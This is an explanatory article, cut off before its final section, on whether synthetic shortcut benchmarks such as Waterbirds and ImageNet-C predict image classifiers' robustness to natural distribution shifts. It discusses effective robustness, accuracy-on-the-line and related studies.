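# Whether performance on synthetic shortcut benchmarks predicts robustness under natural shift

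## What are synthetic shortcut benchmarks, and what would it mean for them to predict natural robustness?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that learns to label photographs by training on many labelled examples. Such networks often come to depend on things that merely accompany an object, such as the water behind a duck or the grass under a cow. Researchers study this with synthetic shortcut benchmarks, which are sets of artificial test images that separate objects from the things that usually accompany them. Most people who read the results, though, care about ordinary photographs. If a new training method raises accuracy on birds pasted onto mismatched backgrounds, should anyone expect it to help on new, unedited photographs from another camera or website? The answer depends on the kind of benchmark and on what "predict" means.

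### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Many papers call this a "spurious correlation". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. A classifier may recognise cows in a meadow but fail to recognise them on a beach. A network for detecting pneumonia did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

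Standard accuracy, measured on held-out data from the same source as the training data, reveals neither failure because the grass and the token appear in the held-out images too. Exposing them requires shifted accuracy, measured on test data from a changed source. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are in the other two corners, so position, shape and the number of white pixels all give the right answer. When they moved the objects, accuracy fell to chance because the network had relied on position.

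Researchers disagree about what makes such a feature objectionable. Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed the machine-learning literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found four objections: the feature is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or its use does social harm. The definition above uses the second objection, generalisation. This matters because one of the best-known synthetic tests compares networks with people, and a feature that people ignore may still generalise well.

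### Datasets with a planted correlation

A planted-correlation dataset ties a chosen feature to the label in the training images, then weakens or reverses that correlation at test time. The standard example is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by cutting birds out of photographs and placing them on new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

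Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network parameters θ with the lowest average loss ℓ, a measure of error, over the n training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This formula does not penalize using the background. An average over test images can also hide the problem, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images that share a label and a shortcut feature. Here is an invented example with the same 95-to-5 mix as the Waterbirds training set.

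| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 37 | 74% |

Overall accuracy is 1,910 out of 2,000, or 95.5%, while worst-group accuracy is 60%. A program that classified each image only by its background would get 95% overall and 0% on its worst group. Suppose a mitigation method, a training or retraining procedure meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, raises accuracy to 80% on both small groups but lowers it to 94% on both large groups. Worst-group accuracy rises by 20 points and overall accuracy falls to 93.3%.

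The real figures look similar. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training with default settings reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Their own method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst. With early stopping, it reached 86.0% on the worst group. Ordinary training with the same early stopping reached 6.7%, so the baseline's worst-group accuracy varies by more than 50 points depending on the settings. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training image, and the researchers tuned it on a validation set with balanced backgrounds. They note that in a typical application, the validation set might be a random sample of the skewed training data.

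Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), reverses the correlation between shortcut and label at test. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. One label in four is flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit cannot expect to beat 75% accuracy. Each digit is then coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% at test, so a classifier that uses only colour gets about 85% in training and 10% at test. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while one given the digits in grey scored 73.0% at test.

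Colour is the better clue in that training data, so the failure is easy to understand. Failure on Waterbirds is more puzzling, because the bird alone determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied this easier situation using digits whose features separate the two classes perfectly. They added a two-valued "background" and reversed its correlation with the label at test. The stronger the correlation in training, the worse their linear classifier did. They attribute the failure to two skews that the correlation introduces into the data, one geometric and one statistical.

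### Tests of a finished model

A cue-reliance test shows an already trained model images in which two cues conflict and records which cue it follows. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) produced 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to four networks already trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection with 1,000 classes used in most of this research. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time. The experimenters told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer, so the score measures a preference and does not directly measure accuracy. Other cue-reliance tests swap the background behind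 an object.

An altered-image test modifies existing images with noise, blur, restyling or adversarial changes (tiny edits computed to cause an error). *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. A network's score is its total error on each corruption as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network, averaged over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. On clean images, ResNet-50's error is about 55% of AlexNet's, so its improvement over AlexNet is smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones.

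ImageNet-C is hardly a shortcut test, because it ties no feature to any label. Hendrycks and Dietterich still hoped that progress on it would come from networks that do not depend on inessential cues, and wrote that better results "should indicate general robustness gains". Much of the argument over synthetic benchmarks is about whether that hope is justified.

Waterbirds, which plants a correlation in its training data, is a test of a training procedure. Researchers train a network on it (Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained weights), and the resulting classifier has only two possible outputs. They can't run that classifier on a test with 200 or 1,000 classes, so only the training method can carry over to other photographs, after fresh training on other data. ImageNet-C and the shape-against-texture images are tests of a particular finished network, which researchers can run on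 new photographs without retraining.

### Natural shift

A natural shift is a change between training and test data that arises from how people collected unmodified images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, where a shift is synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness. They want both kinds because real changes in scene, object type or lighting lack the precise definition that a given amount of blur has. Most of the natural test sets reuse ImageNet's classes.

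- ImageNetV2 is a new test set whose makers closely followed the original ImageNet collection process. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) the models lost 11% to 14% in accuracy on it, and their order stayed almost exactly the same.
- ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced photographs with controls over background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it.
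- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 renditions, such as paintings and toys, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch holds sketches of ImageNet classes and is a close relative of ImageNet-R.
- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), holds 7,500 real images that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
- WILDS, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collects shifts that occur "in the wild" and reaches beyond the ImageNet variants.

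"Natural" here describes the images, which researchers may still stage or select deliberately. ObjectNet's makers deliberately chose the backgrounds. ImageNet-A's makers downloaded labelled photographs and removed those that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Results on ImageNet-A depend heavily on that choice of network. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet do little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while models above that level improve steeply. However, *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that images which fool ResNet-50 also reliably fool other models.

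Some datasets fall between synthetic and natural. CelebA contains unmodified photographs of celebrities, and Sagawa and colleagues used it to predict hair colour, which correlates with gender in the data: only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Nobody planted the correlation, but the researchers knew where to look for it, whereas with most new photographs they would not.

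### Four meanings of "predict"

The loosest claim is that models which do well on the synthetic test also tend to do well under natural shift. A stricter claim is that mitigation methods rank the same on both tests, so the best method on one is also the best on the other. The causal claim is that changing a model or its training to raise the synthetic score also raises the natural score. A fourth claim is that the same kind of failure occurs in both settings, for instance that networks also rely on backgrounds in unedited photographs.

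A small invented example shows how the correlation differs from the other claims about scores. In it, three networks of increasing size go through ordinary training and then training with a mitigation method.

| Network | Ordinary training: synthetic / natural | Mitigation method: synthetic / natural |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 / 50 | 65 / 49 |
| Medium | 70 / 60 | 75 / 59 |
| Large | 80 / 70 | 85 / 69 |

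Across the six models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.94, and it is driven by model size. Yet for every network the method raises the synthetic score by five points and lowers the natural score by one, so the two scores rank the training procedures in opposite order. In real collections of models, the correlation is usually driven by standard accuracy. Researchers therefore compute effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift minus the value expected from its standard accuracy.

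Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred images correlates with accuracy on new ImageNet-style test sets better than most synthetic measures do, but models trained on such images gained no substantial effective robustness on those test sets. Method rankings can differ even between benchmarks made for the same purpose. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

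The causal claim can be true even when synthetic scores rank methods incorrectly. For example, one method might stop a network from using backgrounds and add 20 points on the synthetic test but only 2 on new photographs. Another might add 5 points on the synthetic test and 4 on new photographs because it also brings in more varied training images. Removing the shortcut helped, but the second method improved more on new photographs despite its lower synthetic score. The ranking can also hold when the causal claim is false. If some methods were tuned more carefully on every dataset, their order would carry over to natural photographs, but raising the synthetic score in some other way might not improve results there.

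Even if networks fail for the same reason on synthetic and natural images, their scores on one may not predict their scores on the other. Networks may well misclassify a cow on a beach for the same reason they misclassify a duck pasted onto an unusual background, but if most errors on new photographs come from odd viewpoints and bad lighting, fixing the background problem will barely improve natural accuracy. Correlated scores don't establish a shared failure either, because a network that is better overall will score higher on both pasted birds and sketches, whatever causes its mistakes on each.

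Which claim matters depends on the decision. A correlation is enough for choosing among trained networks, even if standard accuracy explains it entirely. Deciding whether to adopt a method because of its Waterbirds result requires the ranking or the causal claim. A hospital worried that its X-ray classifier relies on a metal token needs to know whether that failure occurs in its own scans, which a correlation across models doesn't establish.

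## How can robustness be told apart from ordinary accuracy?

A new network may beat an old one on a shifted test set because it is a better classifier overall, not because it is more robust. Standard accuracy is a confounder because it affects scores on both synthetic shortcut benchmarks and naturally shifted test sets. Unless researchers control for it, scores on almost any two tests will seem to predict each other.

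*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under nuisance changes of increasing strength. Larger networks lost less accuracy than smaller ones and so appeared more robust, but they also had higher standard accuracy. The paper therefore reports the partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, which is the correlation that remains after removing what standard accuracy explains. In DeiT3, a family of image networks, it was −0.358, so the larger networks did somewhat worse under shift than their standard accuracy would suggest. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same correction to language models, where scores on two shifted tests would otherwise correlate mostly because better models do better on both.

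A correction like this requires an estimate of the accuracy under shift that models with a given standard accuracy normally reach. That estimate is easy to make for many sources of data.

### Accuracy on the line

Models rank in almost exactly the same order by accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. To find out how general this is, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and ran more than 100,000 test evaluations. The models ranged from old methods, such as nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training images), to modern neural networks. They trained each model on one source of data, tested it on held-out images from that source and on images from a changed source, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

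Miller and colleagues first rescaled both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which takes an accuracy and returns the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers a much larger distance than going from 50% to 51%. Other researchers use the logit, ln(x/(1−x)), which has nearly the same effect. Miller and colleagues found that the points lay much closer to a straight line after either rescaling.

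The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from ImageNet with the same ten labels | 0.991 | 949 |
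| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects (estimating pose) | The same with changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife camera photos, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
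| Wildlife camera photos, networks trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Most of these fits are very tight. Miller and colleagues list the last one with the others, but its line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

The lines mostly run below the diagonal on which the two accuracies are equal, so models do worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Older theory does not lead one to expect this. It bounds the difference between a model's two accuracies by some distance d between the two sources of data:

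$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

Two models with the same standard accuracy could differ widely in shifted accuracy and still satisfy this bound.

Changes to ordinary training moved models along the line but rarely off it. On CIFAR-10.2, R² stayed at 0.99 when Miller and colleagues varied network size and training settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets as small as 1% of the images. Taori and colleagues had found much the same on ImageNet, where training on as little as one thirty-second of the images, or on 125 of the 1,000 classes, changed accuracy but not robustness to the ImageNetV2 shift. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the line predicts the shifted accuracy of any ordinarily trained model to within one percentage point, provided the model saw only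 the original training data.

They also looked for shifts where the pattern fails, and found some. The worst was Camelyon17-WILDS, where models must detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation, meaning training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably. The chest X-ray classifier described earlier also failed at a new hospital.

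One possible cause is that many patches come from the same slide and resemble each other, so the test set holds fewer independent images than its size suggests. When Miller and colleagues simulated this by filling the CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images, the scatter grew much more than when they did the same to the training set. Other exceptions were a version of the wildlife task that split training and test images differently, and some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, especially random pixel noise, where R² was 0.44. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard and shifted accuracy can move in opposite directions, for instance when training labels are noisy and the data contain many nuisance features.

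Checking whether accuracy on shifted images follows a line when plotted against ordinary accuracy normally requires labels for those images, which a hospital with new scans may not have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a check that needs no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks make the same prediction does too.

### Effective and relative robustness

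Where a line exists, it supplies the missing estimate. Taori and colleagues write acc₁ for standard accuracy, acc₂ for shifted accuracy, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at a standard accuracy of x. The effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Effective robustness, ρ, is the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to standard models. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and one above it has positive ρ. "Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) uses two models to show why this measure is needed. Model A has 80% standard accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy, while model B has 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while A loses only 5.

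To calculate ρ in an example, suppose the line is logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.55, an equation invented for illustration. Model A has an acc₁ of 0.80, and logit(0.80) is 1.386. Subtracting 0.55 gives 0.836, which converts back to an accuracy of 69.8%.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 69.8% | +5.2 points |
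| B | 90% | 76% | 83.9% | −7.9 points |

The drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness in general because its normal size depends on standard accuracy, although comparing the two drops would have led to the same conclusion here. On this line, a model with 50% standard accuracy should lose about 13 points, one with 80% about 10, and one with 95% about 3. A loss of 8 points would be better than expected for A and worse than expected for B.

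Effective robustness can mislead too, because a model can rise above the line by getting worse. Suppose an ordinary network on the invented line has 85% standard accuracy and therefore 76.6% shifted accuracy, and someone retrains it with a mitigation method and ends up with model A. Its effective robustness goes from 0 to +5.2 points, yet it now makes more mistakes on both kinds of images. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings about, where f is the original model and f′ the model after the method:

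$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

In this case τ is −1.6 points. Conversely, replacing a network on the line at 80% with a larger one on the line at 85% gives a τ of about +7 points but a ρ of 0. The larger network is better for anyone who uses it, but the improvement is in accuracy, and there is no reason to credit it to a robustness method. Taori and colleagues ask for both ρ and τ to be positive, and few of their 204 models met this standard.

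Adversarial training means training a network on images edited to cause errors. One test scored networks on the worst frame in each group of near-identical video frames. The adversarially trained networks' effective robustness (ρ) averaged +6.7 points on this test, but the relative robustness (τ) of those with the ResNet-50 design averaged −8.5 points. Someone choosing by effective robustness alone would have picked networks that did worse on the test than ordinary ones.

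Miller and colleagues describe an even easier way to get above the line, which is to guess at random some of the time. If a ten-class network on the invented line has 90% standard and 83.9% shifted accuracy, replacing one answer in five with a random guess lowers these to 74% and about 69%. The line predicts about 62% shifted accuracy at 74% standard accuracy, so the network now has an effective robustness of about +7 points, but its relative robustness is about −15 points. This works because mixing in guesses moves a model along a straight line in raw percentages, and that path is curved on the rescaled axes. A positive ρ is therefore hard to interpret when a method also lowers standard accuracy a lot, as methods against shortcuts often do.

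The baseline also has to fit the test in question. Taori and colleagues computed their baseline, β, from 78 models trained on ImageNet with no step aimed at robustness. The fit had an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply once a model passes ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, so they fitted separate lines below and above that point. On the upper line, each extra point on ImageNet corresponds to at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Someone who compared raw ImageNet-A scores could easily mistake a small rise in standard accuracy for a large gain in robustness.

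By this measure, most of the robustness methods in their collection gave little or no benefit on new photographs. The main exceptions were some networks trained on far more data. Even the best of these among the more accurate networks had a ρ of only 1 to 2 points on the sets they call dataset shifts, which include ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. A network trained on 300 million Google images had a ρ of −0.23 points on those sets.

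### Why models fall on a line

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives an early explanation of why models' accuracies on the original and new test sets can be linearly related. In its example, both test sets contain easy and hard images, but in different proportions. If accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of accuracy on the easy ones across models, then so is total accuracy on each test set. The two totals are therefore linear functions of each other. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not claim that real test sets are this simple.

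Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, base their explanation on a condition they can check, that image classifiers make similar mistakes. If the mistakes are perfectly nested, a stronger model gets right everything that a weaker model gets right, plus some more. Suppose three such models have standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The images then fall into four layers: 60% that all three models get right, 10% that only the better two get right, 10% that only the best gets right, and 20% that none gets right. Each step up in accuracy is exactly the size of one layer. If the layers stay roughly the same size in the new data, each step up in shifted accuracy will be about as large as before, and the three models will lie near a line on a plot of shifted against standard accuracy. Mania and Sra prove a limit on how far the middle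 model can fall from that line, which depends on how much the layer sizes change.

The argument requires both nested mistakes and a limited shift, as two counterexamples show. In the first, the mistakes are nested but the shift is drastic. The share of images that only the two better models classify correctly grows from 10% to 40%, and the share that only the best model classifies correctly falls to zero. Accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line through the other two. In the second, the shift is no larger than the one measured between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models make their mistakes independently. The accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points off the line. With nested mistakes, a shift of that size could have moved it by at most 5.5 points.

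Real networks come reasonably close to the nested case. Across 66 ImageNet models, the chance that the weaker of a pair gets an image right while the stronger gets it wrong was always below 9%, and for 76% of pairs it was below 5%. The theorem assumes this chance is exactly zero, so it explains the tight fits only approximately. It still implies that, on a shift as mild as ImageNetV2, a network far from the line must make different mistakes from the other networks. A method that doesn't change a network's pattern of mistakes therefore won't move it far from the line.

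Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on the geometry of the data. Each image is a point x in d dimensions, and the label y is +1 or −1. Images of each class form a round cloud (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ, centred at μ for one class and at −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θᵀx. Its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\,\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

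This is where the probit scale comes from. Now let the shift rescale the centre and move it in a random direction Δ of length 1, so that it becomes aμ + bΔ, and let the spread become cσ. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{b}{c\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line with slope a/c that is the same for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is tiny, typically about b/(cσ√d). In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, linear classifiers followed the predicted line, and so did nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method that the proof does not cover. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized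 Risk Minimization* (2022) extends such results to a broader class of linear models and to shifts that make the task easier or harder.

Under this model, the line should break if an adversary picks Δ based on the tested classifiers, because the second term then no longer vanishes and classifiers with equal standard accuracy can differ in accuracy under shift. Planted-correlation datasets are close to this case, since their makers reverse the feature that ordinary training tends to pick up. This is a reason to doubt that results on them will follow the pattern of ImageNetV2. A network may also end up above the line if it was pretrained on other data that carried information about Δ.

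The remaining condition concerns the shape of the clouds. Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together, whereas pixel noise adds equal variation in every direction. In the Gaussian model, adding such noise to clouds that are not round breaks the linear trend. Miller and colleagues tested this by corrupting CIFAR-10 with noise that varied in the same directions as the photographs, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the mismatch in directions is one cause of the pixel-noise exception, but they admit that their theory does not explain why artificial fog gives a clean line and pixel noise does not. The trend also cannot hold at very low accuracy. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports linear trends for classifiers with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet, and its theory predicts that weaker ones approach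 random guessing on both tests.

### What the baseline depends on

Both explanations treat the training data as fixed, and the baseline depends on that. Miller and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet. After further training on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images, these networks did better on both tests and stayed on the usual line. After further training on the wildlife photographs, they formed a different line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs without any training on CIFAR-10 also formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal.

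Much of the interest in this question comes from CLIP, a kind of network that learns to match images with their captions. It can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the classes, by comparing each image with a short description of each class. CLIP networks seemed to have far more effective robustness than any ImageNet network. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that most of this gain comes from the choice of standard test.

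One study compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned web images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. For each group, a fitted line predicted shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. When standard accuracy was measured on ImageNet, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models' line. When it was measured on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models lay mostly above the YFCC models' line. This happens because a model scores poorly on a standard test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts a low shifted accuracy and the actual shifted accuracy looks high by comparison.

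Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard accuracies at once, x on one training source and y on the other:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

Here expit is the inverse of the logit, and the weights w and the constant b come from a least-squares fit. The baseline is now a plane rather than a line. The table gives average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet for models trained on ImageNet, LAION (another set of captioned web images), or mixtures.

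| Training data | Models | ImageNet as the only standard test | Two standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 points | −0.02 |
| LAION | 14 | +5.96 points | 0.00 |
| Mixtures | 56 | +3.32 points | +0.16 |

The −5.05 in the first row reflects the choice of baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to ordinary ImageNet models, so those models have an effective robustness of about zero. Shi and colleagues fitted a single line to all 107 models, and the LAION models pulled it upwards, so ordinary ImageNet networks fall below it and look fragile. Two papers can therefore correctly report different effective robustness for the same network on the same photographs.

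Some of the improvement in the last column is automatic, since the least-squares fit included these models and a second predictor always improves a fit. But the gain on some tests is too large to be explained this way. For ImageNet-R, R² was 0.216 with ImageNet accuracy alone and 0.982 with both accuracies. Shi and colleagues also tried downloaded models that were not used in the fit. For CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. WiSE-FT, which averages a network's weights from before and after further training, kept 4.68 points on average and 10.21 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the WiSE-FT result, because it is unclear what the training data of an averaged network are.

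The plane is a narrower test than the line because it compares training methods after allowing for the data. It can therefore support the claim that CLIP's method has no special robustness. Someone who needs to classify sketches may still do well to choose a network trained on web images, such as CLIP, even if its advantage comes from the data rather than the training method.

These results also suggest how large ρ must be to be worth taking seriously. On CIFAR-10.2, a single line fitted to models with different training data had an R² of 0.981, but its predictions were still off by 2.2 points on average. An effective robustness of two points against a similar baseline is therefore weak evidence that a method improves robustness, since it is smaller than the baseline's average error.

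Work on newer models suggests that accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted images still follow a line within a family of models, but that no single line fits every family. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) plotted vision-only models together with vision-language models, which learn from images and text, on four shifted test sets, and each group formed its own line on every one. The two groups fell on a common line when the paper replaced standard accuracy with the severity of a model's mistakes on ordinary images, measured by how far apart the right and wrong answers are in a tree of classes. By this measure, calling a husky a wolf is a milder mistake than calling it a truck.

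Researchers still disagree about whether captions themselves make models more robust. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), vision-language models take 14 of the top 15 places on shifted accuracy. The best reaches 0.87, against 0.79 for the best self-supervised model (one that learns from images without labels) trained on a large dataset. The paper concludes that something linked to language helps beyond the amount of data, but these figures are not adjusted for standard accuracy. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) made a more controlled comparison by training CLIP and DINO, a self-supervised method, under identical settings apart from the captions. The two scored 65.8% and 66.4% on ImageNet and did about equally well on robustness tests such as ImageNetV2. Those tests closely resemble the original test sets, so captions might still help with drawings. *DINOv3* (2025) is evidence against this,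 since its self-supervised network matches the strongest caption-trained models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The training data look like the better explanation, though only the paired CLIP and DINO experiment isolates the effect of captions.

What counts as a shift is also uncertain for networks trained on huge web collections. ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test for a network that has seen only ImageNet photographs, but a web collection may well contain many sketches. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that the familiar shifted test sets have become less challenging for such models. Computing effective robustness properly also requires a standard test that matches the training data, and outsiders cannot build one if the data are private. These problems do not affect a comparison between a mitigation method and ordinary training on the same images, provided neither starts from a pretrained network,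 because both then share the same standard test.

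## Does robustness to artificially altered images carry over to natural shifts?

Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that gains on corrupted images would carry over to natural ones. If altered images were a reliable stand-in, researchers could skip most of the work of finding, checking and labelling new images for natural test sets, because a labelled photograph keeps its label when it is blurred.

### The comparison across 204 models

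Taori and colleagues ran the largest comparison of its time. They assembled 204 ImageNet networks and tested them under 213 conditions, which came to about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with some intervention meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet holds. (The three groups add up to 194, a gap the paper does not explain.)

The altered images covered 20 kinds of corruption, most of them in two versions, along with a restyled copy of the ImageNet test set and four adversarial attacks. The natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video. Two of the video tests score a network on a single frame from each clip, and the other two score it on the frame it does worst on among about 20 near-identical neighbours.

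A non-standard network's effective robustness (ρ) on a test is its distance above or below the line for standard models. Across these networks, the correlation between ρ on corrupted images and ρ on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, was r = 0.24. Between adversarial attacks and ImageNetV2 it was r = −0.05. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, so a network's ρ on corrupted images is very little help in predicting its ρ on ImageNetV2.

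The table gives the correlations for all the natural tests. The ImageNetV2 row comes from a second calculation in the paper's appendix and differs from the headline figures by 0.01.

| Natural test | ρ on corruptions | ρ on adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
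| Single video frames (YouTube) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst of neighbouring frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst of neighbouring frames (YouTube) | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The video tests stand out, perhaps partly because video frames often suffer from motion blur and compression, which are also among the artificial corruptions. These tests are small, though (1,109 and 2,530 images), and the baseline for the single YouTube frames fits less well than the others.

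Taori and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues (2019), who found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on YouTube video frames and accuracy on images with colour changes such as brightness and saturation. After controlling for standard accuracy, Taori and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. One of their networks shows why the higher figure is misleading. It was trained on images with altered saturation, and it lost only 1 point of accuracy when they altered the saturation of the test images, compared with 12 points for an ordinary network. On the video test, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

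These results concern images altered after they were taken. The 86 interventions include adversarial training, image augmentation and changes to network design, and none targets a planted correlation. Taori and colleagues left out distributionally robust optimisation, the family of methods that includes group DRO, because they knew of no networks already trained with it on ImageNet. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a method that succeeds on Waterbirds will help on new photographs.

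### Do some corruptions predict better than others?

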